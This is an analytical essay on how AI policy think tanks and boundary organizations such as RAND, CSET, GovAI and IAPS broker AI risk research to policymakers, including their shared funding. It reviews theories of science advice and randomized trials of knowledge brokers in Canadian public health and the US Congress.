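# Think tanks and boundary organizations as brokers of AI risk evidence

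## What think tanks and boundary organizations do with AI risk research

Think tanks and university centers bring much of the research on AI risk to policymakers. Their staff read technical work on what AI systems can do (and often do some of it themselves), explain it in terms officials can use, and present it to legislatures and government departments in reports, briefings and testimony. Several of the best-known ones get much of their money from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which raises the question of whether the money affects their conclusions or only how neutral they look.

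An official may have to decide how much security the government should require at data centers that train advanced AI models. A thief there would want a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The relevant research covers network intrusion, hardware, employee vetting and the abilities of foreign intelligence services. The official probably trained in law or economics, so she can't tell a careful paper from a careless one in these fields, and she has other work to do.

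Legislatures have the same trouble. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp*, which describes a course that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI gives to congressional staff, says that these staff help shape AI policy and struggle to keep up with the field. The institute has a reason to say this because it offers the course, but the claim is not surprising.

*Knowledge brokers* are people and organizations that move research between those who produce it and those who make decisions, adapting it along the way. Someone who only forwards papers is not a knowledge broker. A *think tank* is an organization outside the core of government that produces research and advice meant to influence policy. A *boundary organization* works between science and politics, draws its staff from both and answers to both.

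Officials ultimately want a *policy option* from these organizations, meaning a specific action they could take, with its expected effects and costs. An example is a rule that data centers above a certain size must withstand a given class of attacker by a given date, accompanied by estimates of the rule's cost and of the thefts of model weights it would prevent. "Protect model weights better" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify an action.

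### The main organizations

RAND is an American nonprofit research organization founded in 1948. Its sponsors include US agencies, allied governments, foundations and companies. It runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent entities that do research for the US government and advise its leaders. RAND typically produces research reports, and philanthropic gifts fund research on questions outside its client work. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology published a strategy paper on artificial superintelligence in September 2026 and added more work in October (RAND, *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*).

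The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It dates from early 2019, runs mainly on gifts, and writes free, data-heavy reports for policymakers. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy alone in the top band of donors, Google.org and the Hewlett Foundation in the next band, and Microsoft and Nvidia further down. In September 2026, the center advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*.

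The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defense and national security. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in February 2007 as a tax-exempt nonprofit, according to *Center for a New American Security*, an entry in the University of Pennsylvania's repository. CNAS takes money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, and requires a letter for each gift stating that CNAS keeps control of the content. It was still raising funds on those terms in July 2026.

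The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford, where Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor, founded it in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI left to become an independent nonprofit in 2021, and by July 2026 it was GovAI in two parts, a US charity and its British subsidiary. It has no clients in RAND's sense; it publishes research for governments and companies and runs fellowships that train newcomers. In a statement from an earlier stage, when another charity was still its legal host, GovAI attributed the majority of its funding to Open Philanthropy and ruled out donations from for-profit companies. (Dafoe chaired its advisers at that time while working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and GovAI dealt with the overlap by asking people with conflicts to recuse themselves.)

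Stanford HAI is a university institute that does research and teaching across the whole of AI. Its most distinctive product for policymakers is the congressional course, which last ran on August 10–12, 2026, when James Landay, a computer scientist, directed the institute.

The youngest of these bodies, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), began publishing in September 2023 (Matsakis, 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*). As of April 2026, IAPS had no charity of its own. Its fiscal sponsor, the California think tank Rethink Priorities, handled its operations, and the Rethink Priorities board had authority over it. IAPS accepts only philanthropic money. It writes policy memos for Congress, the executive branch and industry, and according to its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, it was working on chips, security and international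 strategy in November 2026.

All six are knowledge brokers, but the other labels fit less neatly. CSET is a university center that also meets the usual definition of a think tank, and it called itself one when announcing a grant. Stanford HAI is not much like a think tank, because policy advice is a fairly small part of its work. RAND is plainly a think tank and also has the best claim of the six to be a boundary organization, because its federally funded centers have to satisfy both a government sponsor and RAND's own research reviewers. IAPS also works between research and government but has no formal duty to anyone in government, so "boundary organization" fits it loosely at best.

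### From a question to a briefing

Brokers first choose which questions to study. CSET draws its agenda partly from what policymakers ask and partly from gaps its own staff notice. At RAND, a sponsor often commissions the work, and donors fund work on matters that are, in RAND's words, "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients. Catastrophic AI risk seems a natural fit for donor funding. Funders can influence what officials read by choosing which questions to pay for, even if they never edit a report.

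Brokers next gather and judge the research, and where the existing papers are thin, they produce evidence of their own. In the RAND interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's AI center, describes joint work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the risks of the most advanced systems. Nevo says the models "couldn't really do much" when the testing began three years earlier. He says they can now direct cloud labs (laboratories that carry out experiments on remote instruction) from start to finish, without human involvement, to design and make a range of potentially worrying products.

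Nevo adds that testing models as agents, which plan and take many steps by themselves, revealed many capabilities that earlier tests had missed. Anyone who knows this will put less weight on a reassuring paper based only on asking a model questions, but an official who has only the papers would have no reason to. Nevo is describing his own center's work in an interview that RAND published, and he gives no figures, so his account is more useful as an illustration of what judging research involves than as evidence of how dangerous the models are.

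According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the US government's center for evaluating AI models had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. This leaves outside organizations to supply more of the public evidence.

Think tanks also translate research findings for non-specialists. RAND has given the US government and leading AI companies recommendations for highly secure data centers, and Nevo explains them by describing the attacker. The most capable states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks. An official who has never read a security paper knows what a hostile intelligence service is, and can then ask which of the recommended protections would stop one.

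Translation can also lose information, probably starting with the qualifications. Nevo says that AI models able to compromise a whole business network, with no skill needed from the person directing them, *could* spread within a year. He thinks attackers will have the advantage in the near term, until defenders catch up. A one-page summary can easily turn that into a prediction that such attacks will happen and that defense is hopeless. The official can't notice the change without going back to the original, and she needed a broker because she couldn't use the original.

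The next step is drafting policy options, which is awkward for organizations that want to look neutral. The IAPS memo *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* sets out actions the government can take now to close gaps in export controls. CSET's *Outpaced* (August 2026) examines why reforms have fallen short in the approval process that federal computer systems must pass before they can operate, and recommends ways to supply secure systems to the military faster. CSET also states that it does not advocate for policies. It reconciles this with making recommendations by treating them as its researchers' assessments of what would serve security. CNAS takes no institutional positions and leaves each author responsible for their own proposals.

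Neither rule shows the official how much of a recommendation is evidence and how much is the author's weighing of benefits against drawbacks. If a report lists several options with their drawbacks, she can do some of that weighing herself, but with a single recommendation she has to trust the author's priorities as well as the facts. Both formats are common, and a reader can't tell from the word "nonpartisan" on the cover which one a report uses.

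The last step is getting the research to officials. Busy officials may well not look for a published report, so RAND has an office that arranges briefings and meetings with its researchers for members of the federal government. RAND's *Congressional Resources* lists the office's contact details alongside recent research and testimony. Testimony puts a researcher's claims on the public record and lets legislators question them. Governments also invite written comments, and IAPS (2025) submitted some while the US administration was preparing its AI Action Plan.

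Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was delivery on a larger scale, with fifteen sessions over three days. One session covered AI safety and robustness, another covered governance, and the rest covered other topics, including chips, energy, health care, schools and national security. Most of the teachers were Stanford academics. The program also included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, at one of the dinners, and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at the closing conversation. So the staff who attended met people with a large commercial stake in AI rules as well as academics. By picking the speakers, an organizer also does some of the choosing and judging described above.

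Researchers can also bring their work into government by taking jobs there. A *secondment* is a temporary post in government for someone who remains employed by a university or think tank. A seconded researcher should be able to answer a question the same afternoon and comment on a draft rule that outsiders won't see until it is nearly final. Others change employers. Former GovAI staff and fellows have taken policy posts in government, at AI companies, and at CSET and RAND. People also move from government to think tanks. Chris Fall led the government's evaluation center in the summer of 2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the center as sidelined. In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2026) announced him as a vice president.

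Some people also hold positions at more than one of these organizations. In April 2026 GovAI listed Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, as an adjunct fellow. GovAI's 2025 board included Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field and presumably helps good work spread, but it means that an official who hears the same view from GovAI, RAND and CSET shouldn't count it as three independent judgments.

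### The funder and effective altruism

Some of these organizations also share a funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a group that recommends charities, and became a separate organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that the couple has given over $4 billion with its help, to causes that include malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015.

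Coefficient Giving compares causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little money others already give, and how much more progress extra funding could buy. In some fields it can check results against a measurement, such as blood lead levels. Nobody can measure a fall in the probability of a catastrophe this way, so for such goals it relies more on qualitative comparison and intermediate aims. Its case for AI work is that competition leaves safety underfunded, because companies gain quickly from more capable systems while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. It therefore comes to AI policy with a view of the problem already formed, as most foundations do in the fields they choose.

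Open Philanthropy is often mentioned alongside *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose where giving does the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic AI risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes Open Philanthropy has supported. Matsakis traces the movement to Silicon Valley and Oxford in the 2010s and describes how its attention shifted from global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare toward humanity's long-term future. She also describes how its reputation suffered after Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency magnate who had been one of its biggest backers, was arrested on fraud charges in 2022.

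Matsakis wrote, as her own opinion, that many of the AI policy groups then appearing in Washington belonged to one ideological tradition, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. It is less clear how far this applies to the older organizations. IAPS has the closest tie, since Matsakis describes its parent, Rethink Priorities, as linked to effective altruism and as a recipient of Open Philanthropy money to study AI governance. She reports that CNAS has also received Open Philanthropy money, but a grant doesn't make the recipient part of the movement, and both CNAS and RAND are older than it.

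## Theories of what makes a broker trusted and useful

An official who learns that several of her advisers share a funder has to decide how far to discount their advice. Since the 1980s, scholars of science and politics have studied the more general questions of why people defer to some experts and ignore others, and what an organization between researchers and government has to do to be useful to both. They wrote about museums, water, fisheries and welfare reform without AI in mind, so their theories need some adapting before they apply to it.

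### Drawing the line around science

In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists distinguish science from other activities when they need to, rather than searching for the feature that separates science from everything else, as philosophers such as Karl Popper had. He used the term *boundary-work* for crediting science with selected qualities in order to place some other activity outside it. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science as practical and tied to observable facts when he argued against clergymen, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against engineers and mechanics, who could claim to be more practical than scientists.

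Both of Tyndall's descriptions were reasonably accurate, so boundary-work needn't involve lying. Gieryn's account predicts that experts will draw the line where it best protects their authority, money or freedom from control, and will redraw it when the threat changes. A reader who accepts this will see the word "nonpartisan" on a think tank's report as a claim to authority, which the think tank may or may not deserve.

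Kennedy (2018), in *Supporting Scientific Advice through a Boundary Organization*, studied the California Ocean Science Trust, a nonprofit that advises the state on marine questions, including whether to leave parts of retired oil platforms in the sea. Oil companies could afford to fund research on that question, but they had a stake in the answer. So did sport fishers, because sunken platforms attract fish. A member of the Trust's staff told Kennedy it was important that "we were only reviewing the science, not the management or policy." Kennedy points out that this assumes science can be separated from policy. He thought the assumption mostly reasonable in this case because policy bodies had already set the question. That reason doesn't apply to a think tank that chooses its own questions.

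It would be natural to conclude that advisers should keep well away from politics. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, draws the opposite lesson from Sheila Jasanoff's research on scientific advice to regulators, which found that blurring the line can make for more productive policymaking than strict separation does. But Guston worries about how far the blurring goes. Scientists might slip into working by the rules of politics without noticing, and politicians by the rules of science. (He doesn't imagine a pure starting point. In his view, science has values in it before anyone politicizes it.)

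### Boundary objects and boundary organizations

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied how people with different aims worked together at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Amateur collectors and professional biologists both used maps of California. The collectors' maps looked like ordinary road maps, while the biologists shaded the same outline of the state by ecological zone. The maps were an example of what Star and Griesemer called a *boundary object*, a shared thing, such as a map, a measure or a threshold, that different groups use for their own purposes while agreeing on what it is.

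Their account predicts that groups can cooperate without first agreeing on a purpose. Guston's example of a boundary object is a patent, which a scientist can use to show that she made a discovery first or to earn money. A politician can count patents to see whether public research is producing results. In AI policy, a good candidate for a boundary object is a threshold on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model).

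The arrangement lasts only as long as both sides accept it. If politicians stop believing that patents measure anything, patents can no longer serve as the shared object. Boundary objects also aren't necessarily neutral. Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argues that making one is always partly an exercise of power.

Guston's remedy was an organization that keeps the boundary stable from day to day. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three conditions that a boundary organization must meet:

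- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and "standardized packages". A standardized package changes how both sides work. An example is a model agreement for joint research between government scientists and private firms.
- People from both sides of the boundary take part in it, along with professionals who mediate.
- It stands at the frontier between politics and science, with distinct lines of accountability to each.

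The last condition comes from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to analyze delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who usually knows more about it. The principal may choose a bad agent because she can't judge candidates' quality beforehand (adverse selection). She may also fail to notice when the agent does less than the task requires (moral hazard). The usual remedies are incentives and monitoring.

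A boundary organization is an agent with two sets of principals, one scientific and one political, and it succeeds by satisfying both. Scientists will withdraw the participation that made it worth consulting if it slants its findings to please politicians, and politicians will stop supporting it if it serves only scientists' curiosity. Guston predicts that a boundary organization becomes stable by answering to outside authorities that make opposing demands, whereas most organizations protect themselves by keeping outside authorities at a distance.

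The Health Effects Institute, one of the five cases at the workshop, applies the same principle to its funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the automobile industry jointly fund it to support and review research relevant to air pollution rules. The regulator and the regulated companies presumably want different answers, so each has a reason to watch for the other's influence. A think tank with one dominant philanthropic funder has no second funder with opposing interests, although it also avoids taking money from the companies that a rule would bind.

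Guston also used the example of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical matters until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. He describes the office as respected and politically neutral, and says it was abolished mainly because the new majority wanted to show fiscal discipline. The example is awkward for the theory because either the office had stopped pleasing one of its principals, in which case its reputation for neutrality mattered less than it seemed, or an organization can do everything right and still lose its budget.

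In 2000, Guston and colleagues called the benefit of boundary organizations a hypothesis and described their workshop as a "plausibility probe" to see whether any real organizations fit the conditions. Others have since applied those conditions more loosely. Kennedy reports more than 2,400 citations of Guston's founding articles and notes that some later authors count any body that helps the two sides interact. In his own interpretation of the Ocean Science Trust, Kennedy treats the public interest as the principal and government officials as agents, while Guston treated the organization itself as the agent. Clark, Tomich and colleagues later studied research programs on natural resources in *Boundary Work for Sustainable Development* and found that participation, accountability and boundary objects were especially important. That is close to Guston's original list, but Guston co-wrote the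 study, so it is weaker support than an independent finding would be.

How many of the AI think tanks meet the accountability condition depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, RAND's federally funded centers come closest, while GovAI and IAPS fail because no official can cancel their work. Some scholars in this tradition would count it as accountability that officials can ignore them. David Cash and others described a climate forecasting center in the Pacific as accountable to local agencies partly because those agencies could stop working with it. By that looser standard, nearly every think tank is accountable to government, so an official learns little from knowing that one meets the condition.

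### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash, William Clark, Guston and others also developed a theory about the advice itself. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they claim that efforts to apply science and technology to decisions are more likely to work when they manage the boundary between knowledge and action in ways that make the information more salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines these three qualities in detail.

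*Salience* is relevance to the choice someone faces. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall, and a forecast that arrives after planting is no use. *Credibility* is whether the audience thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. *Legitimacy* is whether the audience thinks the process was unbiased and fair, and considered the values and concerns of the people involved.

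Audiences differ in how they judge all three. A state's water planners may trust a survey because good geologists wrote it and others reviewed it, while local landowners dismiss it because the geologists don't know the local conditions. Cash and colleagues add that people who can't evaluate the technical content judge credibility "by proxy", looking at who took part, whether the organizations involved have been right before, and whether interests rather than science seem to have decided the result. An official who can't follow a think tank's paper on AI security, for example, could judge it by the think tank's donors. People also find information more credible when others already do, so a think tank's reputation could rise or fall a long way without any change in the quality of its work.

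Cash and colleagues argue that advice fails if its salience, credibility or legitimacy falls below some minimum, however high the other two are. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its intended readers, the parties to the international biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. For missing legitimacy, they cite the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, when participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

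Their best success story is about groundwater in southwest Nebraska. Farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal geologists built the model and had it reviewed, and local technicians supplied measurements from wells. The brokers were the manager of the local water district and a county extension agent, whose job is to connect farmers with university research. Several districts in Texas also wanted to limit pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no close links to researchers and lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents or to choose among rules. The contrast fits the theory, but Nebraska and Texas also differ in other ways, such as their groundwater law, and a handful of case studies can't separate the effect of the brokers from the effects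 of those differences.

The theory's most relevant point for think tanks is that raising one quality can lower another. Bringing officials into the research helps scientists answer the right questions, but outsiders may then suspect that politics shaped the answers. Keeping officials out has the reverse effect. Including more groups can make a process fairer but move the discussion away from what the decision maker needs to know. Sometimes one step improves several qualities, as when local data made the Nebraska model more accurate and more acceptable to farmers. Cash and colleagues found no formula for balancing these qualities.

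Suppose a government department has eight weeks to draft a rule on testing AI models for their ability to help someone build a biological weapon. It asks a think tank which tests to require. The think tank could consult engineers from the companies that train the largest models, who know of unpublished test results. That would probably make the advice more technically sound, but smaller developers and public health groups that were left out could fairly complain that the big companies had helped write their own rule. The think tank could include them too, but that would take more than eight weeks, and the advice would arrive too late for the department to use.

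Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018) found similar trade-offs outside the environmental field. For *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, they interviewed 35 senior staff and found that designing an advisory committee often meant trading quality, relevance and legitimacy against each other. However, they were looking for trade-offs and had built their interview guide around those three qualities. They also concluded from the interviews that a fully independent committee needs autonomy from the institutions that convene or fund it, from those its members come from, and from those it advises. A gift letter that leaves a think tank in control of its content, like the one CNAS requires, meets part of that standard at most.

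The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to brokers. First, Cash and colleagues say that the minimum level of each quality varies by issue and over time, but they don't specify those levels. After any failure, one can usually find a quality that fell short, so the theory is hard to disprove and works better as a checklist than as a prediction. Second, the theory only explains influence. A report could strike everyone as relevant, sound and fair and still be mistaken, and an official who used it would be worse off for trusting it.

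### Advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was more concerned with what advisers do to the range of choices in front of a decision maker. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he describes four roles:

- A *pure scientist* publishes findings and takes no part in deciding what to do about them.
- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions that the decision maker asks, and stays out of the argument over what to choose.
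- An *issue advocate* uses research to argue for one course of action, or a few, and so narrows the options.
- An *honest broker of policy alternatives* lays out the options and looks for new ones, so that the decision maker can choose according to her own values.

Pielke considers all four roles legitimate and thinks the right one depends on the kind of dispute. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so accurate information about the storm more or less settles what they should do. He calls this "tornado politics". In "abortion politics", people disagree about goals and even about what the problem is, and more facts won't resolve the disagreement. A pure scientist or science arbiter can help a good deal in tornado politics, but in abortion politics anyone who wants to connect research to the decision has to advocate or broker.

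Pielke objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which an adviser claims to be reporting the science while using it to push a particular policy. Opponents of the policy then have to attack the science, and a disagreement over values turns into an argument about whose studies are right. If he is correct, a think tank that hides its advocacy risks both its own credibility and that of the research it relies on.

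Suppose a think tank recommends a single rule requiring every data center above a certain size to be able to withstand a capable state attacker by a given date. By Pielke's test, this is issue advocacy. It is open advocacy if the think tank states that it gives more weight to preventing the theft of model weights than to avoiding construction delays, and that someone with other priorities might prefer a different rule. It is stealth advocacy if the report presents the rule as what the technical evidence requires, because evidence about hackers cannot determine how much delay is worth accepting. A statement that the organization "does not advocate" wouldn't change this.

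The same think tank would be closer to an honest broker if it compared the rule with alternatives, such as a weaker standard, government insurance, security help for companies that ask for it, or no new rule, and estimated what each would cost and prevent. The official would then have more to read and decide, which she may not want, particularly if she has two days and asked for a recommendation.

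The test is harder to apply once we count the options policymakers already have. Suppose a legislature is considering only a ban on large data centers or no action. A think tank that campaigns for the security rule is plainly an advocate, yet it gives the legislature a third option. Several competing advocates can together produce a wide range of choices even if none of them is an honest broker. They will do this only if they disagree, which is one reason to care whether they share a funder. Pielke thought that honest brokering usually takes a group of experts with varied views, because one person rarely knows all the options or sees past her own preferences.

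### Medvetz on think tanks

The sociologist Thomas Medvetz, unlike the others, wrote specifically about think tanks. *Think Tanks in America* (2012) describes them as organizations that depend on four neighboring fields (universities, politics, business and the media) without fully belonging to any. He borrows the term *capital* from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used it for any resource that people in a line of work hold and compete for. *Spanning the boundaries between policy, politics and science to solve wicked problems* uses the same idea to describe translating research for policymakers as converting one kind of capital into another.

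In Medvetz's account, a think tank needs some academic, political, commercial and media credit. It gets academic credit from degrees and scholarly work, and political credit from knowing how government works and having access to the people in it. Commercial credit comes from being able to raise money and sell its services, and media credit from being able to attract attention. Too much emphasis on one kind can hurt a think tank's standing with other groups. If it behaves too much like a university, politicians find its work slow and abstract, and if it gets too close to a party or a donor, it starts to look like a lobbying firm. If Medvetz is right, think tanks will keep adjusting the mix and seeking whichever kind they lack.

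The AI policy organizations fit this description fairly well. CSET has academic standing through Georgetown, and RAND and GovAI get more access through former staff who now work in government than they could by publishing reports. Stanford HAI's congressional course draws on several kinds of credit by bringing together professors and executives.

Medvetz doubts the usual claim that think tanks are independent. They need resources from all four worlds, and people in each can make demands in return. He argues that what think tanks call independence is mostly playing these dependencies against each other so that none is too visible. He also thinks the growth of think tanks has made it harder for scholars with no such ties to influence public debate, since politicians can usually find a think tank whose experts already agree with them. *Attaining legitimacy in policy knowledge* is more hopeful.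 Drawing on work by Eyal and Pok, it argues that the space between fields has no fixed rules, so people, ideas and tools can move through it more freely than inside a university or a ministry.

Under Medvetz's theory, a large philanthropic grant could strengthen or weaken a think tank's independence. It relieves the pressures that come with seeking corporate sponsors and government contracts. But it also leaves the think tank without other funders to offset the main one's influence, whereas an organization with ten modest funders can risk annoying one of them. The theory gives a reason to look closely at concentrated funding but doesn't establish which effect is larger.

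### Objections to the theories

The most general objection is that nobody can be a neutral broker. A broker has to decide what the problem is, which experts to consult and which options to include, and none of these decisions can be made without value judgments. Kennedy, who admires the Ocean Science Trust, concedes that the line between Pielke's honest broker and his stealth advocate is very thin, because a broker can frame a problem in powerful ways without meaning to. For example, a broker who compares five licensing schemes for AI models offers plenty of choice but still assumes that there should be licensing.

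Policymakers may not want neutrality. Hering (2015), in *Do we need "more research" or better implementation through knowledge brokering?*, reports that scientists want to reason from evidence to a recommendation, while policymakers often look for evidence to support a solution they already favor. She also observes that some boundary organizations stay neutral, some advocate openly, and others get a reputation for advocacy because of who funds them. The theories offer little guidance on how an organization can show that such a reputation is undeserved.

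The objection seems right, but it doesn't follow that all brokers are equally partial. A reader can check whether a report includes options its funder would dislike, whether it gives their benefits as well as their costs, and whether it separates the evidence from the authors' preferences. Some organizations can do better than others on each of these, even if none is perfectly neutral.

Most of this theory comes from environmental policy, so it may apply less well to AI risk. The original case studies by Cash and colleagues cover groundwater, El Niño forecasts, crop research and fisheries, all of which had established research fields. In Nebraska, the brokers could draw on hydrology, agronomy and economics, and the collaboration had been running since the 1970s. Research on catastrophic AI risk is much younger, and its researchers still disagree about basic questions, including how likely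 a catastrophe is.

The ability to check predictions may matter even more than the age of the field. Cash and colleagues note that credibility can change over time as users ask whether the scientists got it right. El Niño forecasting was fairly new in the 1990s, but an island's water manager could compare a forecast with the rain that fell. Some AI claims can be checked this way, such as a prediction that models will pass a certain test within a year, but claims about the probability of a catastrophe mostly can't be checked in time to be useful. If officials can't learn from a broker's record, they will presumably rely more on proxies such as the university's name, the author's former job and the source of funding.

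Hering argues that the questions scientists find most exciting, which are still in dispute, don't usually supply the most usable information for policy. A broker in water management can therefore skip the latest dispute and pass on what the field already agrees about, but a broker in AI risk has much less agreed material to use and often has to explain the dispute itself.

The two-principal model also fits AI poorly, because it depends on a scientific community that is separate from the interests at stake and can hold a broker to its standards. In AI, many of the leading researchers work for the companies that regulation would apply to, and those companies hold much of the best evidence. A think tank that wants to satisfy the scientific side has to decide whether to treat those researchers as its scientific principal or as an interested party, and Guston's conditions provide no basis for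 choosing.

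## Trials and reviews of knowledge brokers

Most of the support for theories of brokering comes from case studies like the one on Nebraska's groundwater, which can't show what would have happened without the brokers. A randomized trial assigns brokers to offices at random, so the offices with and without one should be similar on average, and a large difference between them afterward is probably due to the broker. Researchers have run few such trials with policymakers. The two most relevant dealt with children's weight and with family policy, which are very different subjects from AI, but they test whether brokering works more directly than case studies can.

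### A trial in Canadian public health departments

Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, compared three ways of getting research on children's weight to the people who plan public health programs. They invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 agreed to take part. Chance put 36 departments in each of three groups for a year:

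- The website group could use an online library of systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and weigh all the research on a question. It held seven good reviews on children's weight, with short summaries.
- The message group had the website and also received seven weekly emails, each linking to one of those reviews.
- The broker group had the website, the emails and a knowledge broker. One full-time broker served 30 English-speaking departments, and a second, working about one day a week, served six French-speaking ones.

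The brokers contacted each department at least once a month and offered a visit of a day or two. They ran workshops, looked out for new research, and helped staff interpret the reviews and fit them into local plans.

For the main outcome, one person in each department rated from 1 to 7 how much a recent program decision had drawn on research. Because critics consider such ratings vague, Dobbins and colleagues also counted how many of eleven practices supported by good evidence each department had adopted, such as pressing schools to hold more physical activity classes. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses (roughly, the range of true effects that would fit the data).

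| Outcome | Change in the website group | Extra change with messages | Extra change with messages and a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of research use (1–7) | +0.74 (0.26 to 1.22) | −0.42 (−1.10 to 0.26) | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.60) |
| Evidence-backed practices (0–11) | −0.28 (−1.20 to 0.65) | +1.67 (0.37 to 2.97) | −0.19 (−1.50 to 1.12) |

Ratings rose somewhat in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The number of practices rose only in the message group. The broker, by far the most expensive method, made no detectable difference overall. Brokers could still have some effect, because the confidence interval allows for a gain of about one practice per department. The trial also can't show that a website is useless, because every group had the website, although Dobbins and colleagues lean toward that conclusion.

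The broker result is odd because departments with a broker also got the emails. If the emails alone led departments to adopt one or two more practices, the broker group should have gained at least as much, unless the broker somehow undid the benefit. Dobbins and colleagues think the brokers may have done this by spending time teaching staff to find and judge research, which could have diluted the message or slowed decisions during the year.

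Chance may also explain part of this result. The message group started about one practice behind the others, and a group that starts unusually low often rises on a second count without any help. By the trial's estimates, it ended with about 6.9 of the eleven practices, compared with 6.2 in the website group and 6.1 in the broker group, a much smaller gap than the 1.67 in the table.

The results varied with what Dobbins and colleagues call research culture, meaning how highly a department values research when it makes decisions. Participants rated this from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.2. In departments with a fairly low rating of 4, the number of practices rose most with a broker and only slightly with emails. In departments with a high rating of 6, the number rose a lot with emails and seems to have fallen with a broker.

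Their explanation is that staff who already value research mainly lack time, so they need only a short email with the right paper. Staff who don't value it have other obstacles, which take a person rather than an email to work on. This is plausible, but they had expected departments with a weak research culture to improve less, and with a broker those departments improved more. They also found no significant differences when they analyzed several organizational characteristics together. I would treat the culture result as a good hypothesis from one trial, not yet as a rule for assigning brokers.

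The trial had practical problems too. Only 88 of the 108 departments completed the final survey, and in 30% of departments the person who answered it was not the person who had answered at the start. About 15% of the broker group never engaged with the broker, and about another 15% engaged only a little. Staff reported their own departments' practices, and one person may not have known everything the department was doing.

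### A trial in the US Congress

A congressional office resembles the audience for AI think tanks more closely than a health department does, because it has to consider party, constituents and the next election, while a health department plans programs under fairly settled mandates. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) ran what they believe was the first randomized trial of a way to increase the use of research in Congress. They randomized 96 congressional offices and, separately, 226 researchers.

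Staff of the program, called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, first meet with a congressional office's aides to learn what they are working on and what evidence would help. They then find researchers with the right expertise, train them in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, and set up meetings. The office can then request a brief, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill. An earlier pilot, described in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, matched researchers with ten offices and drew 79 requests for evidence, so at least some aides want this kind of help.

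In the trial, control offices got publicly available research materials and control researchers got a standard training course. The subject was child and family policy. Crowley and colleagues looked at bills introduced in the six months after the program began and surveyed aides about the value of research. They distinguished three uses of research:

- *Conceptual use* changes how someone understands an issue.
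- *Instrumental use* directly informs a decision.
- *Tactical use* defends or attacks a proposal that already exists.

Aides in the program rated conceptual use 7% higher than control aides did (p = 0.04). Their ratings of instrumental use (p = 0.77) and tactical use (p = 0.36) didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

Offices in the trial introduced 405 child and family bills in those six months, and 108 of them contained language about research. According to the trial report, "23.30% more" of the program's offices than of the control offices introduced a bill with such language, and 20.76% fewer introduced a bill without it. Program and control offices were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind. They also hadn't differed in the six months before the trial, which makes it less likely that the program's offices were keener to begin with.

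The 23% difference could be in percentage points or relative to the control group's figure. About 65% of all the offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the groups were equal in size, a gap of 23 percentage points would mean that about 77% of program offices and 54% of control offices did so. A relative gap of 23% would mean about 72% and 58%, a difference that could easily arise by chance with around 48 offices in each group. The report's main text includes no confidence interval or p-value for this result.

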